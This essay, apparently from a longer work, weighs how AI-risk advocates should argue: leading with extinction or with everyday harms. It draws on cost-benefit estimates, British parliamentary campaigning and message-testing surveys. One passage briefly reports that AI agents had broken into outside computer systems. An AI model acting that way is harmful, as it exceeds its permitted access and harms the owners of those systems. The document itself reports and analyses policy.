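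Organisations also measure success by frequent events. Leicht says that AI safety has no visible measure of progress. The inference here is that managers will fill the gap by counting whatever happens often. If a fund guards against a catastrophe with a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, there is about a 95% chance that the catastrophe won't happen during a five-year grant. In that case, a fund that prepared well and a fund that did nothing will both report no catastrophe. If one of them can also report 4,000 fewer sick days, its backers will ask for more work that reduces sick days.

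The people who get everyday benefits from a programme can become its lobby. Suppose a county laboratory tests sewage for unknown viruses and, as a by-product, sends hospitals a weekly flu report. When the county cuts the budget, the hospitals write letters to save the flu report. Nobody writes in support of the search for unknown viruses, because it has found none, so the laboratory drops it. Leicht describes a similar problem within a movement, where people who joined over jobs or the environment set its direction. Extending this point from a movement's members to a service's users is a modest inference.

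Finally, allies can gain a veto. The parents' group in the last section's example took a deal and left, but an ally who stays can also stop the others from acting. Suppose five groups agree to back only bills that all of them accept, and a senator offers a short bill on testing the most powerful models. An AI safety group would take it, but the union refuses because the bill contains nothing on workplace software and passing it would use up the senator's interest. If each group independently has an 80% chance of accepting any given offer, all five will accept only about a third of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, but MIRI describes the underlying worry in its strategy, where it expects most laws meant to prevent extinction to be "ground down into ineffective compromises" as politicians trade one clause for another.

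Putting catastrophe at the centre helps more with some of these problems than with others. An organisation that talks only about extinction still has nothing to count in most five-year periods, and it also gives up sick days as a measure. The better remedy for poor measurement is probably to test for the worst case directly, for instance by timing how quickly the county laboratory detects a harmless virus added to the sewage. A purifier contract can likewise specify a minimum rate of cleaning. But when the district asks why it should pay for a faster machine than it needs for colds, someone has to insist on that clause and explain that it is there for a pandemic, and a district that has heard only about attendance has no reason to agree.

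### One word, several meanings

Members of a coalition may not notice that they want different things. In *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences* (2023), the AI researcher Andrew Critch reports asking many people what they meant by "consciousness". Their answers varied far more than they realised, since each seemed to use the word for whichever inner experience they valued for its own sake. They could therefore all agree that consciousness matters morally. Critch coined the term "conflationary alliance" for an alliance held together by a word that its members understand differently.

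Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements also bring together people with different reasons, but the voters in his endangered-species example agree about what the law will do. People in the alliances Critch describes agree on a word, and may not know that they disagree.

Critch wrote about consciousness, not coalitions on AI policy, but his argument could easily apply to "safety" too. A parent calls a chatbot safe if it won't encourage a teenager to harm herself, while a researcher at MIRI calls a system safe if it won't kill everyone once it is cleverer than its makers. Both will welcome a new "office of AI safety", and the misunderstanding does no harm until somebody writes the office's job descriptions. Then whichever side is better organised defines the word, and the other discovers that it has spent years campaigning for something else. Coalition members can protect themselves by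 asking each other early on what would count as failure, but an advocate who has kept quiet about extinction can't ask without revealing why the answer matters.

### Soares's argument for candour

The argument from candour is about persuasion, and it would apply even to an advocate with no allies. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) says that many people who understand the danger are too timid when they talk to politicians. He uses "courage" to mean naming what you think is the real problem, which has little to do with tone. He is happy for an advocate to tell a senator politely that they can disagree and still work together where their interests overlap.

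He describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024. He had urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest thing any of them said was that future AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. They had chosen this milder subject to suit the official, who replied with much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping people "completely off the map", perhaps starting within three years.

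Soares's second claim is that understating a danger gives listeners a reason to doubt it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares asks why anyone who expected everyone to die would propose that, and thinks politicians sensed something "fishy". He quotes Senator Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance, who attacked AI regulation for helping China or the established companies, as a sign that they saw SB 1047 as a dispute about an ordinary industry.

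A modest request can make people doubt that those making it expect a catastrophe. Suppose a senator thinks it equally likely that a bill's drafters do or don't expect extinction. She guesses that drafters who expect it would settle for annual reports 20% of the time, and that drafters who don't would do so 80% of the time. When she reads a bill that asks for annual reports, her estimate of the chance that its drafters expect extinction falls from 50% to 20%. The effect disappears if she assumes that all drafters ask only for what can pass, because then both kinds would write the same bill. Politicians often see requests limited to what can pass, so the effect is probably weaker on them than on ordinary voters.

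MIRI took much the same approach in public. It spent most of its history on technical research and turned to raising the alarm more recently, as its fundraising appeal explains (MIRI, 2025). In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) gave three reasons for being blunt. First, many organisations already offer a milder version in public, although plenty of their staff agree with MIRI in private, so nobody was making the candid case publicly. Second, audiences know when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI, and it believes only the full message could motivate them to do so. MIRI accepts that officials may stop inviting it to meetings for a while.

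Soares's evidence comes mainly from people he asked to endorse the book. Of seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. He acknowledges that famous people who received unsolicited emails mostly didn't reply, that most elected officials declined to comment, and that no member of Congress who praised the book privately would do so publicly. The praise still surprised a friend who had helped draft SB 1047 and had thought a milder bill might have passed. But people can call a book important without supporting its demands, and Soares did not send a gentler book to a similar group for comparison.

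Commenters on his post disputed how widely the lesson applies. One argued that a tougher SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and asked which opponent a stronger bill would have won over. Soares answered that, as far as he remembered, he had expected a franker bill to be less likely to pass but better for the debate, though hindsight might be affecting his memory. The same commenter thought that politicians had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023.

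Candid advocates will also say different things, because they hold different beliefs. Soares suggests telling a listener that AI is "your most likely cause of death", which is honest only if the speaker believes it. An advocate who puts the danger at 1% would have to say so. One commenter warned that people regularly hear appeals to a small chance of a huge disaster and have learnt to ignore them, and Soares replied that advocates who fall back on such appeals do damage. One researcher in the comments could not honestly say that the AI race should simply stop, since some ways of stopping it might make things worse. Kaufman's side has the same difficulty with engineered pandemics, since few biosecurity advocates claim that one is likely to kill the person they are talking to.

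### What plain warnings have won so far

The evidence from Britain is better than the book's. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a ban on superintelligence, asked members of the UK's parliaments to sign a statement whose first sentence mentions "the risk of extinction from AI". García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, recalls that the staff and MPs who first saw the draft all said nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". She gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, and by the end more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

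*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a 2026 assessment by members of a group that works with ControlAI, counted 125 signatories by 5 May. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Roughly three staff did this work, and they started with no contacts in Parliament. The assessment compared the campaign with eight others, including several on climate, and found it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The assessment discloses its writers' conflict of interest.

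These figures refute the prediction that nobody would sign. They don't show that the plain message worked better than a milder one, because ControlAI never tried a milder one on a similar set of MPs, and politicians who accept a meeting about superintelligence are already more curious than most. The statement is also gentler than MIRI's language. It attributes warnings of extinction to Nobel laureates and company heads, and itself claims only that superintelligence would compromise national and global security. It also praises specialised AI for boosting growth and public services. In July, Fortune (2026) described the campaign as an effort to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat.

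García Martínez says that support spread by itself once 40 or 50 people had signed, because colleagues felt safer joining. The published totals suggest steadier growth, at roughly seven signatures a month up to February 2026 and eight a month from then until May. But her account of the early months, when signatories took the largest personal risk and were the hardest to find, may explain why members of Congress praised Soares's book only in private.

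In September 2026 many more people began to speak openly about the danger of AI. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance above 10% within a decade. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a newsletter from that month, describes people saying aloud what they had already thought. In such a cascade, each person who speaks makes it easier for the next to do so.

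Politicians answered the warning directly. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, told Washington to "wake up", and that Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of the House on AI. Cruz, whose earlier remarks Soares had counted as a sign of failure, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". President Trump said he had no such concerns. Khanna (2026), a post by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna, mistakenly described the two researchers as one person who had resigned and given the 10% figure. The post demanded a federal agency like those for nuclear power and aircraft, certification of containment before release, and criminal penalties for companies that skip certification. These demands are far more proportionate to the danger than annual reports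 were, as Soares would have predicted.

However, the warnings came from employees of a leading AI company, after AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. A campaigner using the same words in 2023 would have had neither advantage. MIRI's own account supports this caution. It said in autumn 2026 that it had warned of extinction for more than two decades and that the policy world had only recently taken notice.

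### Whether a plain message can pass a law

McCoy's side can easily reply that signatures and speeches are not laws, and the British figures support this. Of the 125 signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, about half of them in the House of Commons, or some 46 of its 650 MPs. ControlAI drew up an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced, but private members' bills of this kind very rarely become law, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' report *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Eleven MPs from three parties also sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, but the Commons had not considered it by May 2026.

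MIRI accepts that it must reach the public, because elected officials want to please voters, but it believes that mild bills won by softening the message have close to zero value. Soares's critic in the comments, by contrast, thought SB 1047 would have reduced the risk of an AI takeover. Suppose a mild bill has a 40% chance of passing and would cut the risk of catastrophe by 1%, while a strong bill has a 2% chance and would cut it by 30%. The strong bill is then the better choice, with an expected cut of 0.6% against 0.4%. If the mild bill would instead cut the risk by 5%, its expected cut rises to 2% and it becomes the better choice. Most of the disagreement over tactics is about how much mild bills would reduce the risk, which nobody has a good way to measure.

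A frank campaign can still bargain. García Martínez advises advocates to decide which parts of a policy are essential and not to lose the whole policy over a minor detail. She also tells them never to change the message to please a party, because politicians talk to each other and will stop trusting someone who tells them different things. Her warning is a practical objection to co-benefit framing whenever its different audiences, such as a school board and a senator, are likely to talk to each other.

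One of the eight campaigns in the ControlAI comparison did get a law passed while naming its danger. Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask in 2005 to win binding limits on Britain's carbon emissions. More than 100 organisations joined under the banner Stop Climate Chaos, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs signed a motion in support. The Climate Change Act became law in 2008. So a campaign can keep the catastrophe in its name and still gather a broad coalition, at least when the public already believes in the danger. Most people in Britain accepted climate change by 2005, but when ControlAI began its briefings in 2024, many of the politicians it met had never heard the case that AI might kill everyone.

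## The case for arguing from present people's interests

Advocates can argue that protection against catastrophes would save people alive today, without promising fewer colds or appealing to the far future. Baum had already pointed out that most global catastrophes could happen soon enough to kill people who are now alive. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley apply to these risks the kind of cost-benefit analysis that governments use for road safety and pollution rules. They conclude that the United States should spend far more on protection even if future generations don't matter.

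Both writers are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that making humanity's long-term future go well is a key moral priority. One well-known longtermist argument is that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of happy lives. They think democratic governments can't base policy on that argument, because many people don't accept its premise and because it demands too much. A government that took it seriously would impose extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would soon remove it. For example, it might cut Social Security, medical care and parks to pay for underground colonies whose residents could never leave.

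### From a century's risk to one citizen's

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For its probability they rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade.

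The world's population should stay below 9 billion until 2035, so a global catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people. An American's chance of dying in one this decade is therefore about 1.03%, or roughly 1% after allowing for those who will die of something else first. The authors estimate that this is about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

The even spread is a simplification. The authors admit that the most dangerous period for AI and pandemics may be more than a decade away, although they expect the world to be better prepared by then.

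### What the package costs and what it buys

Their package includes prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, better protective equipment, safer laboratories and research on AI safety. Their cost estimate starts with the $88.2 billion that the Biden administration requested for pandemic preparedness over five years, doubled to cover ten. They add a national network that looks for unfamiliar genetic material in wastewater, which would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. They also add $80 million a year for the treaty that bans biological weapons, and $10 billion each for nuclear measures and AI. The total is $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. About 94% of the unrounded total goes to biological threats and only 3% to AI, although AI makes up more than half of the estimated risk.

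They expect this spending to cut the decade's risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To make the figure plausible, they ask readers to imagine a vast number of worlds like ours that differ in the things we are uncertain about. They think the spending would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand.

This argument uses the value of a statistical life to put a price on the lives saved. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $700 to reduce their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $7 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so economists would value a statistical life at $7 million. Economists estimate what people will pay by asking them or by looking at their choices, such as how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range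 from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The paper uses the lowest figure. If the risk of global catastrophe falls by 0.1 percentage points, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Officials value future benefits less than immediate ones, so the paper assumes that the government pays the full cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit is $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion, against a cost of $400 billion. Americans already alive would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion.

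These assumptions are deliberately cautious. The authors think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. Combining that cut with the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate gives benefits of $8.05 trillion, about 20 times the cost.

The estimated reduction in risk is the paper's least well-supported number, because it rests on the authors' own judgement and a thought experiment. On the paper's cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, roughly a thirtieth of the decade's risk. Someone who thinks the true risk is a tenth of Ord's estimate would need the package to remove about a third of it to break even.

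The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion for AI alone, also without valuing future generations. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during COVID-19 in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In his model, the ratio of protective spending to consumption should equal the product of the risk (1%), the value of a person's remaining life (about 180 times a year's consumption), and how strongly spending reduces the risk. He puts this last number at 0.01, meaning that a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%. The product is 1.8%.

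Jones then ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of assumptions, and the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. Gilson (2026) reports that in about a third of them the best level was zero, because the risk was negligible or the spending did too little. Even 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, about 300 times what Shulman and Thornley set aside each year for AI. Standard methods therefore support spending more, but they give little guidance on how much until we know what it can achieve.

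### Why this isn't co-benefit framing

The main calculation counts only deaths in catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, so it leaves out sick days, test scores and even pandemics on the scale of COVID-19. An advocate who uses it has to name the catastrophe, so the audience learns the main reason for the proposal.

The argument can also support measures that have no everyday use but might save people who are alive now. For instance, the package includes taking American nuclear missiles off hair-trigger alert and promising to keep AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons.

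The paper comes closest to a co-benefits argument in a footnote on pandemics about as bad as COVID-19. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the annual chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 points would be worth up to $32 billion a year. The package's pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics this bad have happened about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent about one in five to break even. This argument is easier to defend before a finance committee because it relies on something that has already happened. But if the measures prevented only one such pandemic in ten, they would cost nearly twice what they saved, unless the committee also counted protection against something worse.

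### Refuges and a promise to stop there

Some measures that longtermists value highly fail this test. Shulman and Thornley call them pure longtermist goods, which do little for the present generation but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is the refuge, which would save at most a small fraction of the people alive today, so those people's safety gives almost no reason to build one. To someone who cares about all the generations that could follow, saving those few people might matter more than anything else in the budget.

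In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley justify spending on refuges by citizens' altruistic willingness to pay, the amount they would give to uphold their moral commitments. The US Department of Justice took a similar approach when it assessed a rule on access to public buildings, and considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make the buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would contribute an average of $5 a year each for refuges, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough to build extensive ones.

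For that to happen, longtermists would have to win people over openly. The authors are optimistic, partly because of a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction, rising to 50% when they were prompted to think about the long-term consequences. But telling an interviewer that extinction is uniquely bad is much easier than paying for a bunker. The $5 is also only an illustration.

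They also advise longtermists to commit themselves, in politics, to asking for no more than ordinary cost-benefit analysis and citizens' altruistic willingness to pay can justify. Longtermists may try to persuade people to care more about the future, but they shouldn't lobby for more than people are willing to fund, even in private or after all their current proposals have been adopted. The reasons are respect for other citizens' preferences and the need for trust, since people may shut longtermists out of politics if they suspect them of planning to impose heavy burdens later. The paper compares this to the philosopher Derek Parfit's story of a stranded hitchhiker, who gets a lift only if the driver believes he will pay on arrival.

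This promise protects the allies of people who fear catastrophe. Leicht worries that a coalition will shift AI safety towards everyday concerns, but a union or a parents' group may equally worry that AI safety advocates will use a shared victory to demand sacrifices nobody agreed to.

The authors think longtermists would give up little by arguing from present people's interests, because those interests already justify the best measures and each further measure achieves less. Suppose that over a decade there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1%. Safer research could halve the first probability, and wastewater monitoring could halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the second removes only another 0.25. This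 reasoning is weaker for refuges, which work after everything else has failed.

### Ord's objections

Toby Ord, whose risk estimates the calculation depends on, raised several objections to an online draft. He agrees that advocates should sometimes lead with present people's interests in policy circles, but doubts that these interests alone can justify enough spending.

Ord's first objection concerns smaller and poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, and its government values a statistical life at about £2 million, which Ord puts at roughly a fifth of the American figure. He therefore expects the package to fail there by a factor of about 25. Thornley replied that the draft's assumptions were very conservative and that countries could share the cost. If Britain paid for everything itself, more favourable assumptions wouldn't quite be enough, since even an American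 benefit-cost ratio of 20 would fall to 0.8 for Britain.

Cost-sharing would solve this, but Ord pointed out that governments find agreements notoriously hard to reach even when all of them would gain. Thornley found some hope in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Sunstein has argued that it succeeded because cost-benefit analysis showed that the United States would gain by acting alone and gain more if others joined. If the cost-benefit estimates for preventing catastrophes are right, the United States would gain from prevention in the same way.

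Ord also objected that a package can pass a cost-benefit test overall even if some of its measures would fail. Suppose half of the $400 billion buys $550 billion of benefits and the other half buys $96 billion. The whole package passes, but a government that follows cost-benefit analysis should fund only the first half. Thornley agreed that this was important and said that, with more reasonable assumptions, each measure would plausibly pass. The finished chapter includes the more favourable ratios but no separate estimate for each measure. Without those estimates, the calculation is better evidence that governments spend too little than that they should fund this particular list of measures.

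The third objection is that this kind of analysis persuades the wrong people. Civil servants who must apply cost-benefit tests may listen, but Ord thinks it has little influence on politicians and voters, and bores or even repels many of them. Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a rule for which measures governments should fund, and that advocates can use other arguments, including longtermist ones, to get those measures adopted. Ord then thought their views were close.

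Given this reply, the argument can help an advocate decide what to ask for, but not what to say to a school superintendent or a senator. Kaufman could follow the rule and still lead with sick days, and Soares could follow it and lead with extinction, as long as he dropped any demand that present citizens wouldn't pay for.

### When drift may be a correction

Shulman, Thornley and Ord all believe that catastrophe is likely enough to deserve a large budget. People who don't believe this may see no loss when money moves to everyday purposes. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that doubts about AI risk may make causes such as poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive. If a fund's trustees come to share those doubts, they should change what it pays for, and they would be correcting a mistake even though its founders might call it mission drift.

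*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, provides the fullest basis for this view. In it, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades and under human control, as electricity and the internet did. Its serious harms would then include lost jobs, inequality, mass surveillance, a weaker press and concentration of power. If AI is normal in this sense, they write, such harms become "far more important" than catastrophic ones.

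They call an AI takeover a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. Their example is an asteroid that in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They don't consider nuclear war speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to settle whether one will happen.

They also reject cost-benefit analysis that relies on probabilities of AI catastrophe. An insurer can count past car accidents, but researchers have no comparable record of AI catastrophes and no precise model of how one would happen. Forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. This objection undermines Jones's calculation more than Shulman and Thornley's. If AI is left out, Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the risk falls from 17% to about 8% for the century, and from 1.85% to about 0.8%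 for the decade. Their package would then have to remove about 12% of the remaining risk, instead of 5%, to achieve the same absolute reduction. That is harder, but most of the package's money was meant for risks other than AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, broadly defined, and sort the measures into four groups. They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, which help however AI develops. These include support for a free press, technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group includes more competition between AI companies and the release of models that anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the measures in this group spread power and strengthen defenders, but admit that these measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

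*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, recommends screening synthetic DNA orders and helping schools, hospitals and power grids find weaknesses in their computer systems. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. The paper says governments have neglected them because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Many people also find it satisfying to put the burden on the companies that create the risk. So even measures with obvious everyday uses have trouble getting funded.

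People with very different forecasts can agree on part of this programme. In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. All five support independent audits of the most advanced systems, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government. They agree that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that AI companies shouldn't be able to advance AI capabilities rapidly in secret. This resembles one of Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, except that the five also set out their disagreements in the same article. The article proposes no limit on how powerful the systems companies train can be, and doesn't discuss how to divide a budget.

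Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that their framework would fail if, within the next decade, companies developed and deployed strong AGI, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top human experts can, but faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about its limits will be irrelevant. The shared forecast in *Common Ground* already looks too cautious. It predicted that AI in early 2029 would still be unable to discover new science independently, yet AI systems settled long-open problems in mathematics in 2026. This weakens the case for moving money on the assumption that progress will be slow, though it doesn't show that a takeover is likely.

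Other critics put present harms first without relying on a forecast. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) accepts that very capable AI could pose extreme risks, but recommends addressing more urgent harms first because researchers have fewer resources. A review in Jotwell, an online law journal, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's case against early safety laws doesn't apply to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or job losses, which people already face.

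A more hostile version of this case holds that talk of extinction is itself harmful. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru considers it a diversion by people who are also investing heavily in AI companies. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued that it encourages an international race and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the Distraction Argument and find its causal claims unproven. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains this better than warnings of extinction do. More investment could also pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the question. Separate experiments have tested whether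 such warnings reduce concern about present harms.

Shulman and Thornley's own method sometimes supports everyday spending, even without the Distraction Argument. Bonan and colleagues estimate that the Milan purifiers returned at least 9.5 times their cost. The catastrophe package returns about 1.6 times its cost on the cautious assumptions and about 20 times on the favourable ones. A fund with a fixed budget that trusted the Milan result and the cautious assumptions would do better to buy purifiers. One that gave more weight to the less favourable Nebraska trial might decide otherwise.

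A shift in spending doesn't correct a mistake merely because the new purpose is worthwhile. The fund that stops buying ultraviolet lamps for schools has good reason to stop if its trustees have reviewed the evidence and concluded that engineered pandemics are much less likely than they thought. But if they stop because school districts ask only about test scores, they have learned nothing new about pandemics. They may still have made a good choice by luck, but their backers have no reason to assume so.

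The direction of the shift matters too. An AI safety group that moves its money to whistleblower protection or early warning systems still funds work that both sides of the forecasting dispute want. If it instead spends the money campaigning for open release of the most powerful models, its original backers may end up funding something they believe makes catastrophe more likely.

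## Does an everyday message win more support?

A message about AI can make people worry more, persuade them to sign a petition or win their support for a particular law, but a message that does one of these may not do the others. An American and a British study each ranked messages by how well they move people to act, and extinction came last in both. It is much less clear whether the messages that ranked higher would win more support for a measure against catastrophe.

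### Ranking the messages

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 American adults which of 18 short messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

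The survey used a method called maximum difference scaling. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages picked at random, and the person had to choose the most and least compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times across the sample. A message scores around zero if people chose it as most and least compelling equally often.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by those about children, where the three messages did about equally well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest scores. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

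These scores are only relative. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the 18 messages could give exactly the same answers as someone who would never sign one. The researchers also didn't ask about any law or policy. The result therefore doesn't show whether a message about jobs would win more support than one about extinction when the proposal is to inspect the most powerful models or limit how companies train them.

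Three messages on each theme are also a small sample of what an advocate could say. One message, about an AI therapist that left the speaker unsure what was real, lowered the average for mental health. A differently worded warning of extinction might also have done better, though the researchers found that theme mattered more than style.

Weapons of mass destruction are also a catastrophic risk, and messages about them did moderately well, especially among Trump voters and the oldest people. The researchers suspect that worries about global security raised these scores. Even so, an engineered pandemic is more like a weapon than an AI takeover is, so the test is less discouraging for biosecurity advocates than for people like Soares.

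The researchers are advocates who work at the agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They want public pressure to produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk, and they write for readers who came to the subject through warnings of mortal danger. It isn't obvious that this biased them towards their result, since people who fear extinction would find their work easier if warnings about it moved the public.

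The researchers combine the test with a June 2025 survey by Seismic of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. About 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. But when people ranked the problems facing society, they put AI well below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The researchers therefore want campaigners to raise AI's salience by linking it to the problems people already rank highly.

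Their focus groups complicate the result for jobs, because participants cared deeply about losing work but rarely treated it as a political matter. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, asked why AI hasn't become a strongly polarising political issue even though people widely expect it to transform the labour market.

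The people who are easiest to mobilise are not always worried about themselves. Seismic sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and recommended starting with a few that vote, protest or sign petitions more than most. One of these groups, the World Guardians, is made up of fairly affluent, socially progressive people who mostly feel their own jobs are safe. They worry about AI in warfare (57%) and in political decisions (54%), and are almost twice as likely as others to fear that AI will make life harder for future generations. A message about their own pay would not address much of what worries them.

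### A British trial with a different winner

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a randomised trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* relies heavily on this trial. Participants read about different harms from AI, and the researchers then measured their willingness to act. On the index they used, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The trial also measured action, and more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end.

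Because the top harm scores exactly 100, the index is probably relative to that harm. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of people would act, and the gap in actual signatures could be much smaller than the gap between 14 and 100. The lab also meant the work to help campaigners. In its appeal for funds, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, it promised to identify messages that increase mobilisation and to advise at least two advocacy organisations. The lab used a randomised design and registered it in advance, which limits how far this aim could have shaped the ranking, although the aim could still have influenced how the descriptions were written.

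Jobs came first in the American test, but its six themes didn't include the environment, which came first in Britain. The British index had no separate entry for children, a theme that did very well in the American test. Rankings like these can help an advocate choose among the tested messages, but an untested message may work better.

The message that won in Britain is also only weakly connected to catastrophe, because people who object to AI's use of water and electricity mostly want to stop or change data centres. The essay on extinction contrasts a petition in a small Pennsylvania town, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre, with the largest protest the campaign group PauseAI had ever held, which drew about 300 people in London. It presents this contrast as a real-life example of the trial's finding. But signing a petition takes much less time than joining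 a march, and the Pennsylvania residents could win with one local decision, which would leave the company free to build somewhere else and train the same model.

How much people worry about an issue is a poor guide to whether they will act on it. According to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026), Social Change Lab found that people worried most about AI-enabled warfare, and the network concluded from this that warfare was the most likely cause of protest. But environmental harms ranked highest on the lab's index of willingness to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found a similar mismatch in experiments with 14,779 people. The effect of persuasion on people's opinions did not predict its effect on their actions, such as signing a petition. This should make advocates cautious about any test that only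 measures how compelling people find a message.

The everyday subject may also matter less than how a message tells its story. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each participant read one short story about biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. For each subject, some people read about a single victim and others read statistics about the size of the problem. Every story raised concern, but stories with a victim raised it significantly more. Messages about children have an advantage here, because parents and reporters can name a child who died after talking to a chatbot, while advocates warning about extinction would have to invent a victim.

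### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

If the Distraction Argument is right that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, Soares's candour makes things somewhat harder for McCoy's allies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants.

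Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's covered its present harms and the third's covered its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much each would matter.

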